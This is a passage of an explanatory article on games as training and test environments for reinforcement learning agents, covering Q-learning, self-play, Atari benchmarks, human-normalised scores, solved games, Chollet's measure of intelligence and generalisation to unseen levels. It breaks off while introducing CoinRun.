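# Games as training and test environments for AI agents: solving a game versus understanding its domain

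## Why games suit learning agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games for about seventy years, both to train programs that learn by acting and to measure how well such programs act. Alan Turing described a chess program in a 1952 paper. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the subject, repeats a common comparison of chess and Go to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, a small, cheap organism on which geneticists can run many experiments.

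A program can play a game better than any person and still fail when the game's levels, colours or rules change slightly. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the program learned how the game works or only a set of responses that happened to win. To see why, it helps to know how a program learns a game and what games provide that most other tasks do not.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is the world it acts in. At each step, the environment is in some state (in chess, the position on the board and whose turn it is), and the agent picks one of the actions the rules allow. The transition function gives the next state or, if chance is involved, as with the dice in backgammon, the probability of each possible next state. The agent receives a reward with the next state, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. An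 episode is one complete run from a starting state to an ending such as checkmate. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns to every state either one action or a probability for each action.

The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards usually discounted. If γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, the return from time *t* onwards is

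G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

States, actions, a transition function, rewards and a discount rate together make up a Markov decision process, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In such a process, the next state may depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier play. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard almost meets this requirement, but the rules against endless repetition also require a memory of earlier positions.

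A corridor of four cells shows how discounting favors shorter routes. The agent starts in the first cell and can move left or right, one cell at a time (left does nothing in the first cell). Entering the fourth cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move earns 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that always goes right collects the rewards 0, 0 and 1, and its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that steps right, steps back and then walks to the end needs five moves, and its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, and the agent would have no reason to take the shorter route. A reward of −1 for every step before the exit, which Sutton and Barto mention for mazes, also favors shorter routes.

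### Learning by trial and error

Anyone can read off the best policy for the corridor. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover it by acting and observing the rewards, with nobody to point out the right move. One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state *s* and action *a*: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After every move the agent corrects the estimate by the rule

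Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there. The bracket holds the error, that is, the difference between what the last step suggests and what the agent had estimated. The learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct at once.

Suppose that in the corridor all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. In the first episode only the final move changes an estimate, raising the one for going right in the third cell from 0 to 0.5. If the agent walks straight to the goal in the second episode, the estimate for going right in the second cell becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because the best estimate in the next cell is now 0.5. In the third episode some of this value reaches the first cell. Over many repetitions the three estimates approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and an agent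 that picks the move with the higher estimate in each cell goes right every time. Knowledge of a reward spreads backwards from the place where the agent found it, one step per visit, which is why quick, easy repetition matters so much.

The agent must also try actions that look worse, since otherwise it might never find the goal or might settle for the first route that works. A simple method is to take the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. How much to explore, and when, is a central question in the field.

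A table of estimates is practical for four cells, but a video game has far too many possible screens, so a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, replaces the table. The network also produces estimates for states the agent has never met, though these may be poor. In Plaat's words, the network assigns an unseen state to "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class".

### Self-play

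In a two-player game, what an agent learns depends heavily on its opponent. A novice who plays only grandmasters always loses and a master who plays only novices always wins, so the results don't show either player which moves were better. Self-play avoids both problems. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, so the opponent improves whenever the agent does. Researchers at OpenAI, among them Mordatch (2017), described the result as a natural curriculum, since an environment full of equally skilled agents is about as hard as it should be at any level of skill. They gave simulated robots simple goals, such as pushing an opponent out of a sumo ring. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the robots learned to tackle, duck and feint, although the environment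 wasn't designed to teach those skills. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play alone.

In self-play, an agent can keep improving against its latest version without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its own habit of playing rock will switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such cycles, in which agents forget how to beat their own earlier versions. One remedy is to train against a uniform mixture of all past versions, but the agent then plays many games against opponents too weak to teach it anything. A refinement is to pick past versions more often the harder they are to beat.

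However, training against varied opponents does not always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in this card game, agents trained against their current selves scored 43.5% against a scripted opponent named Smart, while agents trained against saved earlier versions scored 40.6%. The difference is small, training was limited, and the paper notes that longer training might favour the more varied opponents.

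### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal publication 2013) introduced the standard platform for single-player video games. The platform wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with 128 bytes of working memory, and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem of the same form. The agent receives the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses among 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with and without the button pressed. Its reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next, and the episode ends when the game does.

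Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party. Independence matters because researchers who build their own test problems tend to build ones that suit their methods, whereas the Atari programmers of the 1970s and 1980s were trying to entertain people. Their games have oddities that a research version would lack. In the Atari version of Pong, for instance, predicting exactly where the player's paddle will go requires knowing the last 18 actions, so a single screen is not a full Markov state.

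The learning methods of the time relied on hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen, and made modest progress. The learning agents beat simple baselines in 40 of 55 games, including pressing buttons at random and repeating one action throughout. In a few games, such as Tennis, the best policy on record was to do nothing, because an agent that does not play loses no points.

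### What a game offers, and what it leaves out

A game's code determines what follows from every action. An experimenter can therefore repeat a run exactly, although in Atari games this means an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent can also use a copy of the game to look ahead. When Bellemare and colleagues let a search algorithm try out moves in the emulator before choosing, it averaged 290,700 points in the game Asterix, compared with 987 for the best agent without that access. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many systems outside games have no simulator and that building one can be extremely difficult.

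A computer can check whether White is in checkmate or the score has gone up, so an agent can receive feedback millions of times without a human judging its play. In most work, the reward is harder to define. The same paper lists rewards that are unspecified, that combine several objectives or that depend on an attitude to risk. Even in games, rewards must be chosen carefully. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning, since an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. Published game scores can mislead an agent in a similar way.

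Games suit trial-and-error learning because mistakes in them, such as losing a life in Space Invaders, do no lasting harm. The experimenter can reset the game after a bad move. The Arcade Learning Environment can also save the exact state of a game and return to it later, so an agent can try every action from the same position. Outside games, a fall down a staircase can break a robot, and giving a patient the wrong drug cannot be undone. According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, respecting safety can matter far more than a high return in many applications, and engineers cannot set safety aside during training.

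Games can also run faster than real time. The Atari emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the original console. Bellemare and colleagues allowed 5,000 training episodes for each game, each lasting up to five minutes. These could take 417 hours at normal speed, but only a little over four on the emulator, not counting the agent's own computation. Later studies used more training. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained agents on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of uninterrupted play, in slightly less than a week.

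A game can also be paused while an agent chooses its next action. The search algorithm that did so well in Asterix took around 15 seconds per action, and the game stood still each time. Real processes run at their own pace, and a farmer testing a new fertiliser gets only one result per season. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists nine obstacles, including the need to learn from limited samples on live systems, the need to act quickly, and delays of unknown length before an action takes effect or a reward arrives.

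The list of possible actions in a game is short and known in advance. An Atari agent has 18 actions and a chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, so random exploration has some chance of finding a useful one. Someone settling a dispute between neighbours can say or do any number of things that no one has listed.

Games offer graded difficulty because designers want beginners to keep playing. Levels get harder, opponents range from weak to strong, and the Atari collection runs from Pong to Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders and locked doors that in 2012 seemed to need planning far beyond the available methods. Few real tasks come in order of difficulty. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) notes that when rewards are rare, an agent must find a long sequence of correct actions with little guidance.

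Finally, people play games and keep score, so researchers can compare a program's result with a human's, although the human scores are less reliable than they seem. Few comparable figures exist for nursing or management.

### The deep Q-network

In 2015 DeepMind published the result that made Atari games a standard test. Its agent, the deep Q-network, follows the Q-learning rule described above but replaces the table with a deep neural network. The network takes in pixels and estimates the value of each action, without hand-made features. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for 49 games, and across them the agent performed at a level comparable to that of a professional human games tester.

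Q-learning with a neural network tends to be unstable, and Toromanoff and colleagues consider the practical techniques that made it converge the main success of the work. The first is a replay memory. Successive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order would give the network an unbalanced sample. The agent instead stores its experiences and trains on samples drawn from the store. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers disabled the replay memory. The second technique uses a separate copy of the network to supply the learning targets, which prevents fluctuations in the estimates from immediately feeding back into those targets.

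The deep Q-network was general in its learning procedure, which trained a separate network for each of 49 games. Plaat observes that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. Later work largely followed the same approach, running one algorithm separately on each of several dozen games and summarising the results in one number relative to human play.

### Scores relative to human play

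That number is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent that plays no better than random button-pressing gets 0%, and one that matches the human gets 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the usual reference values are 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human tester. An agent with 16.1 points therefore scores (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8, or 50%. The formula makes results comparable between games that award points in ones and games that award them in thousands. It also produces huge percentages in games where the human barely beats random play. In Boxing, the reference values are 0.1 and 12.1, so an agent that reaches 100 points scores over 800%. A few such games can dominate an average, so many studies also report the median.

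A more serious weakness is that everything depends on who the human was. Seaquest, a game about a submarine that rescues swimmers, makes the point well. The beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited, a person who had never played an Atari 2600 game, averaged 156 points. Holding down one well-chosen action for the whole episode earned 160. The professional tester's average, by contrast, was 42,054.7. The best learning agent of 2012 scored 665 points. With the usual random score of 68.4 as the zero point, that agent stands at 1.4% of human level by the tester's standard and at 681% by the beginner's. (The scores come from separate studies with different conditions, so the percentages are rough, but no difference in conditions is likely to explain a gap of that size.)

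The best human players score far higher than the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the tester's scale. Rainbow, then a leading agent that combined six improvements to the deep Q-network, had a median of roughly 200% on that scale, which sounds superhuman. When the world records were used as the 100% mark and playing time was unlimited, its median fell to 2.83%, and it beat the record in three games. A claim of superhuman play can therefore depend heavily on which humans the agent is compared with. These results are from 2019 and don't show the limits of later agents.

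Scores also depend on playing time. Some studies stopped each episode after five minutes and others after thirty, and in a game where the agent never dies, the longer limit yields about six times the score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already shown how much evaluation methods had diverged. Even so, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's scores as fixed references for 26 games.

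### Testing on the training game

A better human baseline would not address the problem of testing an agent on the same game it trained on. Bellemare and colleagues noted that machine-learning researchers consider it poor practice to train and evaluate a system on the same data, because the result can grossly overstate its performance. They therefore tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others. The precaution was worthwhile, since one method that had done reasonably well on the five did much worse on the rest. But it only guarded against overfitting by the researchers, who might otherwise have adjusted a method to suit particular games. The agent still trained on each of the fifty games for 5,000 episodes, then played its 500 test episodes in that same game, with the same levels and graphics.

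For years, researchers normally tested agents under the same conditions they trained them in. Toromanoff and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes, which removed the separate test phase. They kept training and test conditions identical because they considered this closer to realistic tasks. This approach makes sense for comparing learning algorithms fairly, but it reveals little about what an agent has learned. An agent that has worked out how balls, paddles and bricks behave in Breakout can finish with the same score as one that has merely fitted its responses to the screens it saw repeatedly.

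## Solving a game, having a skill, and understanding a domain

When people say that an AI has mastered a game, they may mean that someone has proved how the game ends under perfect play, that a program plays better than any person, that an algorithm can learn each of many games from scratch, or that one trained agent can play many games. Showing that the program understands the game requires separate evidence.

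### Solved games

In checkers, chess and Othello, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. Solving such a game means finding that result, at least for the starting position. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three strengths of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but no strategy for reaching it. A weak solution adds a strategy for both players that a computer can carry out with reasonable resources. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

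Checkers has a weak solution. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but a weak solution can skip most of them. Suppose a game lasts four moves and the player to move always has three options. There are 81 possible games, but a strategy for the first player fixes two of the four moves and has to cover only the opponent's nine possible sequences of replies. The checkers team at the University of Alberta had to solve only 19 of the game's three-move openings. A weak solution doesn't guarantee correct play from positions that its own strategy never allows to arise.

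Othello, with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw according to Takizawa. His perfect player is a short script that looks up the position in a table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses an existing search program, Edax, for the rest of the game.

### Playing better than people

A program can beat every human long before anyone solves the game. Chinook, the Alberta team's checkers program, won the world championship in 1994 by using rules of thumb to guess the best move, as Science News recounts, and the proof came 13 years later. (Marion Tinsley, the champion who had beaten Chinook in 1992, had to withdraw from the 1994 rematch, according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007).)

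AlphaZero shows the same gap between superhuman and perfect play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against leading programs. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo but lost eight, and in Go it lost 40 games to its predecessor. The unbeaten record in chess does not show perfect play either, because chess has not been solved.

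### One algorithm, many separately trained agents

Most chess programs before AlphaZero contained a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge. AlphaZero started with only the rules and an untrained neural network. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. A search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely visited. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better training targets.

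Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero with almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games. Plaat calls it the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. As with the deep Q-network, however, only the algorithm was general, and DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game.

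MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, was not given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three-part network in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first part turns the screen or board into an internal state, the second predicts the next internal state and the reward for a proposed action, and the third predicts good moves and the eventual return. MuZero plans by searching through these predictions instead of through the real game. It matched AlphaZero in the three board games and reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041% across 57 Atari games. It needed 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of uninterrupted play.

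DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a world model, handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed group of settings, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch. A single world model shared between domains was still a goal for future research. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to collect diamonds. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to learn the task from a fixed set of recordings, without playing.

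One agent that plays many games is therefore a different achievement. Early attempts trained one network on several Atari games at once. Lake and co-workers, whose paper is discussed in the next part, called the benefits for learning new games modest. A single trained language model can attempt any game that someone can describe or show to it, though it may not play well.

### Four tests for understanding

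Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, but four abilities are plausible signs of it, and an experimenter can test each one.

A player who understands a game should be able to predict the effects of actions it has not tried. A tester can check this by pausing the game, proposing an unusual move and asking what would happen. The player should also be able to pursue a new goal under the old rules without long retraining, and to adjust quickly when a rule changes. Speed matters because almost any learning agent will adjust if it can retrain from scratch. Finally, the player should be able to explain the game. A fair way to judge the explanation is by how much it improves a beginner's play. Explanation is the least reliable sign on its own, because skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do, and a player can recite a strategy guide without understanding it.

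*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the test of new goals with the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish give extra points, while bears, geese and cold water are fatal. The player must complete the igloo and reach it before time runs out.

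Lake and colleagues list eleven other goals that leave the rules unchanged, such as getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, beating a friend playing beside you by only a little, finishing each level at the last possible moment, and touching every floe exactly once. A person who has played for a few minutes can make a reasonable attempt at all of them, but the deep Q-network would need retraining for each.

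The reason is that the network's Q-values assume good play afterwards, so picking the action with the lowest estimate may not lead to the lowest score. Suppose one action always leads to 5 points, while another leads to 10 points with good play and 0 with bad play. Their estimates are 5 and 10. An agent that picks the lower estimate gets 5 points, although it could have got 0 by picking the other action and then playing badly.

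Suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor from the previous section must now reach the exit in exactly five moves. The finished Q-table contains values such as 0.81 and 0.9, but no record of where each move leads. An agent that knows the transition function can try out sequences before moving and find that right, left, right, right, right works.

MuZero's learned world model doesn't settle the matter in its favour, because Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its internal state only to predict rewards, good moves and returns. Nothing required that state to match the true state of the game. In Go, search with the learned model worked as well as search with the real rules. Extra planning helped much less in Atari games, which the researchers thought might be due to inaccuracies in the model. Training on Frostbite's score also wouldn't require the model to track which floes the player has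 already touched, if that makes no difference to the points. MuZero could therefore plan well for the old goal and still lack the information it needs for the new one.

One objection to this test is that the deep Q-network had no way to receive a new goal. Lake and colleagues accept that a network can learn several tasks on the same screens if its input includes the goal, but they point out that adding a task takes substantial further training. They were criticizing the agents of 2016. An experimenter can give a current language model a new goal in one sentence, and so can run the Frostbite test on it directly.

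They also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would ruin the network's play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) later found that Frostbite scores of around 300 fell to 11 or less when the ice floes started in different places.

### From a superhuman score to understanding

Many people infer understanding directly from a superhuman score. Written out, the inference is:

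1. The program scores higher than the best human players.
2. A player can score that high only by choosing good moves in nearly all the situations that come up.
3. Only a player that understands the game can choose good moves in so many situations.
4. So the program understands the game.

The first premise can be checked by measurement, and the second is close to a definition of playing well. The argument depends mainly on the third, and a lookup table is a counterexample to it. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, and a player who follows a list of the best move for each unfinished one never loses. But the list doesn't record what a move does to the board. It doesn't help a player who wants to lose on purpose, and it gives the same moves even if diagonals stop counting.

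In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, describes a program for playing video games that stores situations together with good actions. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar old one. It generalises very little, and more data does not improve its ability to generalise. Yet Chollet argues that it could solve any video game for which unlimited training data can be generated, given a dense enough sample of situations.

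Inferring general ability from skill at a game works better for people than for machines, because we know more about people than their scores. Nobody is born knowing chess, and nobody can memorise a good move for every position, so someone who plays well must have used more general abilities to learn it. Chollet thinks we carry this assumption over to machines, where it doesn't necessarily hold.

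Defenders of the inference can reply that no such table could exist for a large game. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, by Plaat's figures. Even at one byte per position, the table would need 10²⁰ times the capacity of a thousand trillion one-terabyte disks. AlphaZero ran on a single machine, so it must have compressed the game by treating vast numbers of positions alike because they share features that matter. On this view, understanding the game means finding those features.

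The reply works against literal tables and limits what a strong chess program can be, but it doesn't restore the third premise. A superhuman player needs good moves only in positions that arise in practice, and it may find them by exploiting features that usually accompany a win but don't produce it. A person can also use a compact strategy without understanding it. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a weak solution for chess on a five-by-five board, a game whose search space is about as large as that of checkers. The proof is short enough for a person to check by hand, and someone could force a draw by following the printed replies without seeing why any of them works. Finding out what a particular network has compressed requires experiments on its internal activity.

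Exhaustive search poses a different problem, because it would do well on most of the four tests, yet many people would hesitate to say that it understands chess. A short program can try every legal continuation to the end of the game and pick the best, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. It contains the rules, so it can predict the effect of any move. It also adapts at once if someone edits a rule or sets a new goal by changing how the final position is scored. People's hesitation probably has to do with how wasteful the search is. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues called this selectiveness "arguably a more 'human-like' approach".

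### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet looks for efficiency in learning rather than in play. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying unlimited practice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) estimates that AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to one.

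He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), most AI tests measure what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the use of stored skills on familiar problems, whereas Chollet wants to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

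In simplified notation, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The tasks are those in a chosen scope, such as all two-player board games. The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and the weight w is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to the threshold, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.

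The other three terms depend on the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the threshold, a measure of how much there is to know. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's initial knowledge supplies. E, for experience, is the total relevant information that the system receives in training and does not yet have, relative to the program's length. If a slow learner has to see the same thing ten times, that information counts ten times. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program still missing given both the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that does best on the training situations.

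Suppose two agents reach the same threshold, both with P = 0.1. The first needs little experience (E = 0.3), and its training supplies only half the solution (GD = 0.5), so its ratio GD / (P + E) is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The second trains on almost every situation it will meet (E = 0.9, GD = 0.1), so its ratio is 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1. A perfect lookup table scores zero however well it plays, because its entries already contain the whole solution.

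Chollet's formula also helps with a dispute about Frostbite. The deep Q-network trained for 924 hours on each game, almost 500 times as long as the human tester practised, and still scored less than 10% of the tester's result on Frostbite. Lake and colleagues report that two of them watched two minutes of expert play and then matched or beat the tester's average within 20 minutes of practice, though in informal sessions. A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience with objects, animals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but replied that machines should also have to use rich prior knowledge to learn quickly, as people do. Chollet's formula includes that knowledge in the denominator, as P, which lowers people's measured efficiency. Nobody knows the value of P for an adult playing Frostbite, so the difference in practice time alone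 doesn't show who learns more efficiently.

The formula cannot be computed exactly, because no general procedure can calculate the length of a shortest program, but it serves as a guide to what a test should control. It also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet mentions as possible additions, so a system that relies on exhaustive search does not score lower for wasting them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself.

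Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise. A tic-tac-toe program that covers every position does not generalise, since it never meets anything new. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new cases from a known distribution, such as fresh levels from the generator that made the training levels. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and he finds it only in humans and perhaps some other animals. At every level, a situation can be new to the system but not to its developers, as when a chess program first meets a position they had prepared it for. Chollet gives more credit when the situation is new to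 the developers too.

### Understanding as a set of skills

One could object that understanding is only a matter of having more skills, since predicting, switching goals, adapting and explaining are skills too. Chollet describes an old view of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, which he associates with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. On that view, a player who passes all four tests differs from one who only wins just in having more skills.

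Chollet rejects the view because a developer can prepare a separate solution to each task on any fixed list. But the view is stronger when the set of skills is open-ended. "Get as close as possible to N points" is 10,000 goals if N can be any whole number up to 10,000, and every further yes-or-no condition, such as avoiding all fish, doubles the number. Separate policies for all of them would soon be impractical, while an agent that knows how floes, fish and bears behave can use the same knowledge for each. A broad enough set of skills may therefore require much of what people mean by understanding. To test whether an agent has such a set, an experimenter must choose tasks that neither the agent nor its developers could prepare for, which is why ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games.

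## Training on some levels and failing on others

The mildest way to give an agent something new is to change only the level. The rules, goal and controls stay the same, but the walls or enemies are in different places. A person who has finished ten levels of a platform game can usually make a decent start on the eleventh, but reinforcement learning agents often cannot. Researchers have measured how many levels agents must train on before they can play new ones.

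### The generalisation gap

A level generator is a program that turns a number, the seed, into a layout. The same seed always gives the same level, and there can be billions of seeds. Let D be the distribution of levels that the generator produces. The experimenter draws N levels from D and trains a policy π on them, then draws M fresh levels from D and tests the policy on those zero-shot, that is, without further training. If J(π, ℓ) is the policy's average return on level ℓ, the generalisation gap is

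gap = (1/N) Σ J(π, ℓᵢ) − (1/M) Σ J(π, ℓ′ⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the N training levels ℓᵢ and the second over the M fresh levels ℓ′ⱼ.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching an exit and nothing otherwise. Its average returns on its four training levels are 10, 10, 9 and 9, a mean of 9.5. On five new levels it averages 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0, a mean of 5, so the gap between training and test is 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because there are so few test levels. Replacing the level where the agent scored 0 with one where it scores 10 would raise the test mean by two points. The gap also doesn't show how high the two means are. An agent that never moves scores 0 on both sets and has no gap, so a study needs to report both means.

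The training and test levels must come from the same distribution. If a generator makes square mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide, a new maze 12 cells wide is an unseen level of the same kind. Testing on a maze 40 cells wide, or one with locked doors, introduces a distribution shift. If the experimenter extends the generator's range to 40 cells, the larger maze falls within the distribution. Success on new levels from the same generator is only what Chollet calls local generalisation.

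### Replaying a game from memory

When a game has a single fixed level, the training and test sets are identical, so the gap between training and test scores is zero whatever the agent has learned. Atari games in the original Arcade Learning Environment came close to this, because almost every game was deterministic (chance played no part) and always started in the same state.

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how far an agent can get when a game always responds the same way to the same actions. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried, with the points each one earned. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action in search of a better one. Because a repeated sequence always earns the same points, one attempt is enough to learn its score. The actions taken so far also determine what is on the screen, so the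 Brute doesn't need the screen as input.

After 50 million frames of training, the Brute averaged more points than the deep Q-network in Asterix (6,909 to 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 to 673). It did worse in the other three games tested, most clearly in Freeway, where it scored 1.1 and the deep Q-network 32.2. In an earlier comparison that used a different evaluation method, it had beaten the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

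Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At every step, with probability ς (usually 0.25), the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the action it executed last:

executed action = the agent's choice with probability 1 − ς, or the previous executed action with probability ς

An agent that has been moving right and now presses left will therefore keep moving right for at least one more step a quarter of the time, and for at least two more one time in sixteen. This would hardly affect a human player, but a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action runs undisturbed only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), and after the first slip the remaining moves no longer fit the situation. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The deep Q-network's average changed little, from 3,501 to 3,123 in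 Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

Some researchers had started each test episode with a random number of idle steps, but this is a weaker remedy than sticky actions because the game stays deterministic afterward. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. *Dopamine* (2018) describes a software framework for such experiments that turns sticky actions on by default. The paper reports that they usually lower scores a little without changing which of two learning agents scores higher.

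### Why random disturbances do not replace new levels

Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the screen. They are much less useful for exposing an agent that looks at the screen but has learned responses only for its training levels. In a maze, a sticky action pushes such an agent into a neighbouring cell of the same maze, where it has probably been many times and learned what to do.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small mazes and tested them on a separate set. The agents moved through each maze collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1, and scores could be negative because running out of time cost a point. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes in all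 four cases. On the test mazes, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The researchers then added sticky actions, random starting positions or both while the agents played their training mazes. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored well under these conditions. Even when the researchers varied the probability of a sticky action, agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 scored almost the same on their training mazes.

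A second experiment measured how much these networks could memorise. In each training maze, the researchers reversed the sign of every object's reward with probability one half, so an object worth collecting in one maze could be worth avoiding in the next. The maze's seed determined the choice, which stayed the same whenever the maze came up again. An agent could therefore score well only by recognising the maze and recalling what it contained. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes averaged 2.0 on those mazes, nearly the maximum, and those trained on 10,000 averaged 1.2. Their scores on new mazes were around zero or below because there was no general rule to learn.

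With ordinary rewards, the type of network also affected scores on new mazes. The scores above come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Networks without these filters also reached 2.1 on 1,000 training mazes, but scored only 1.6 on new ones, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

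### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game, CoinRun, to measure the gap more precisely. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Touching any obstacle, fixed or moving, kills it. The coin gives the only reward, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps if nothing else has ended it. (Moving the coin elsewhere creates a level of a different kind and raises a different problem, about what goal the agent has learned.)

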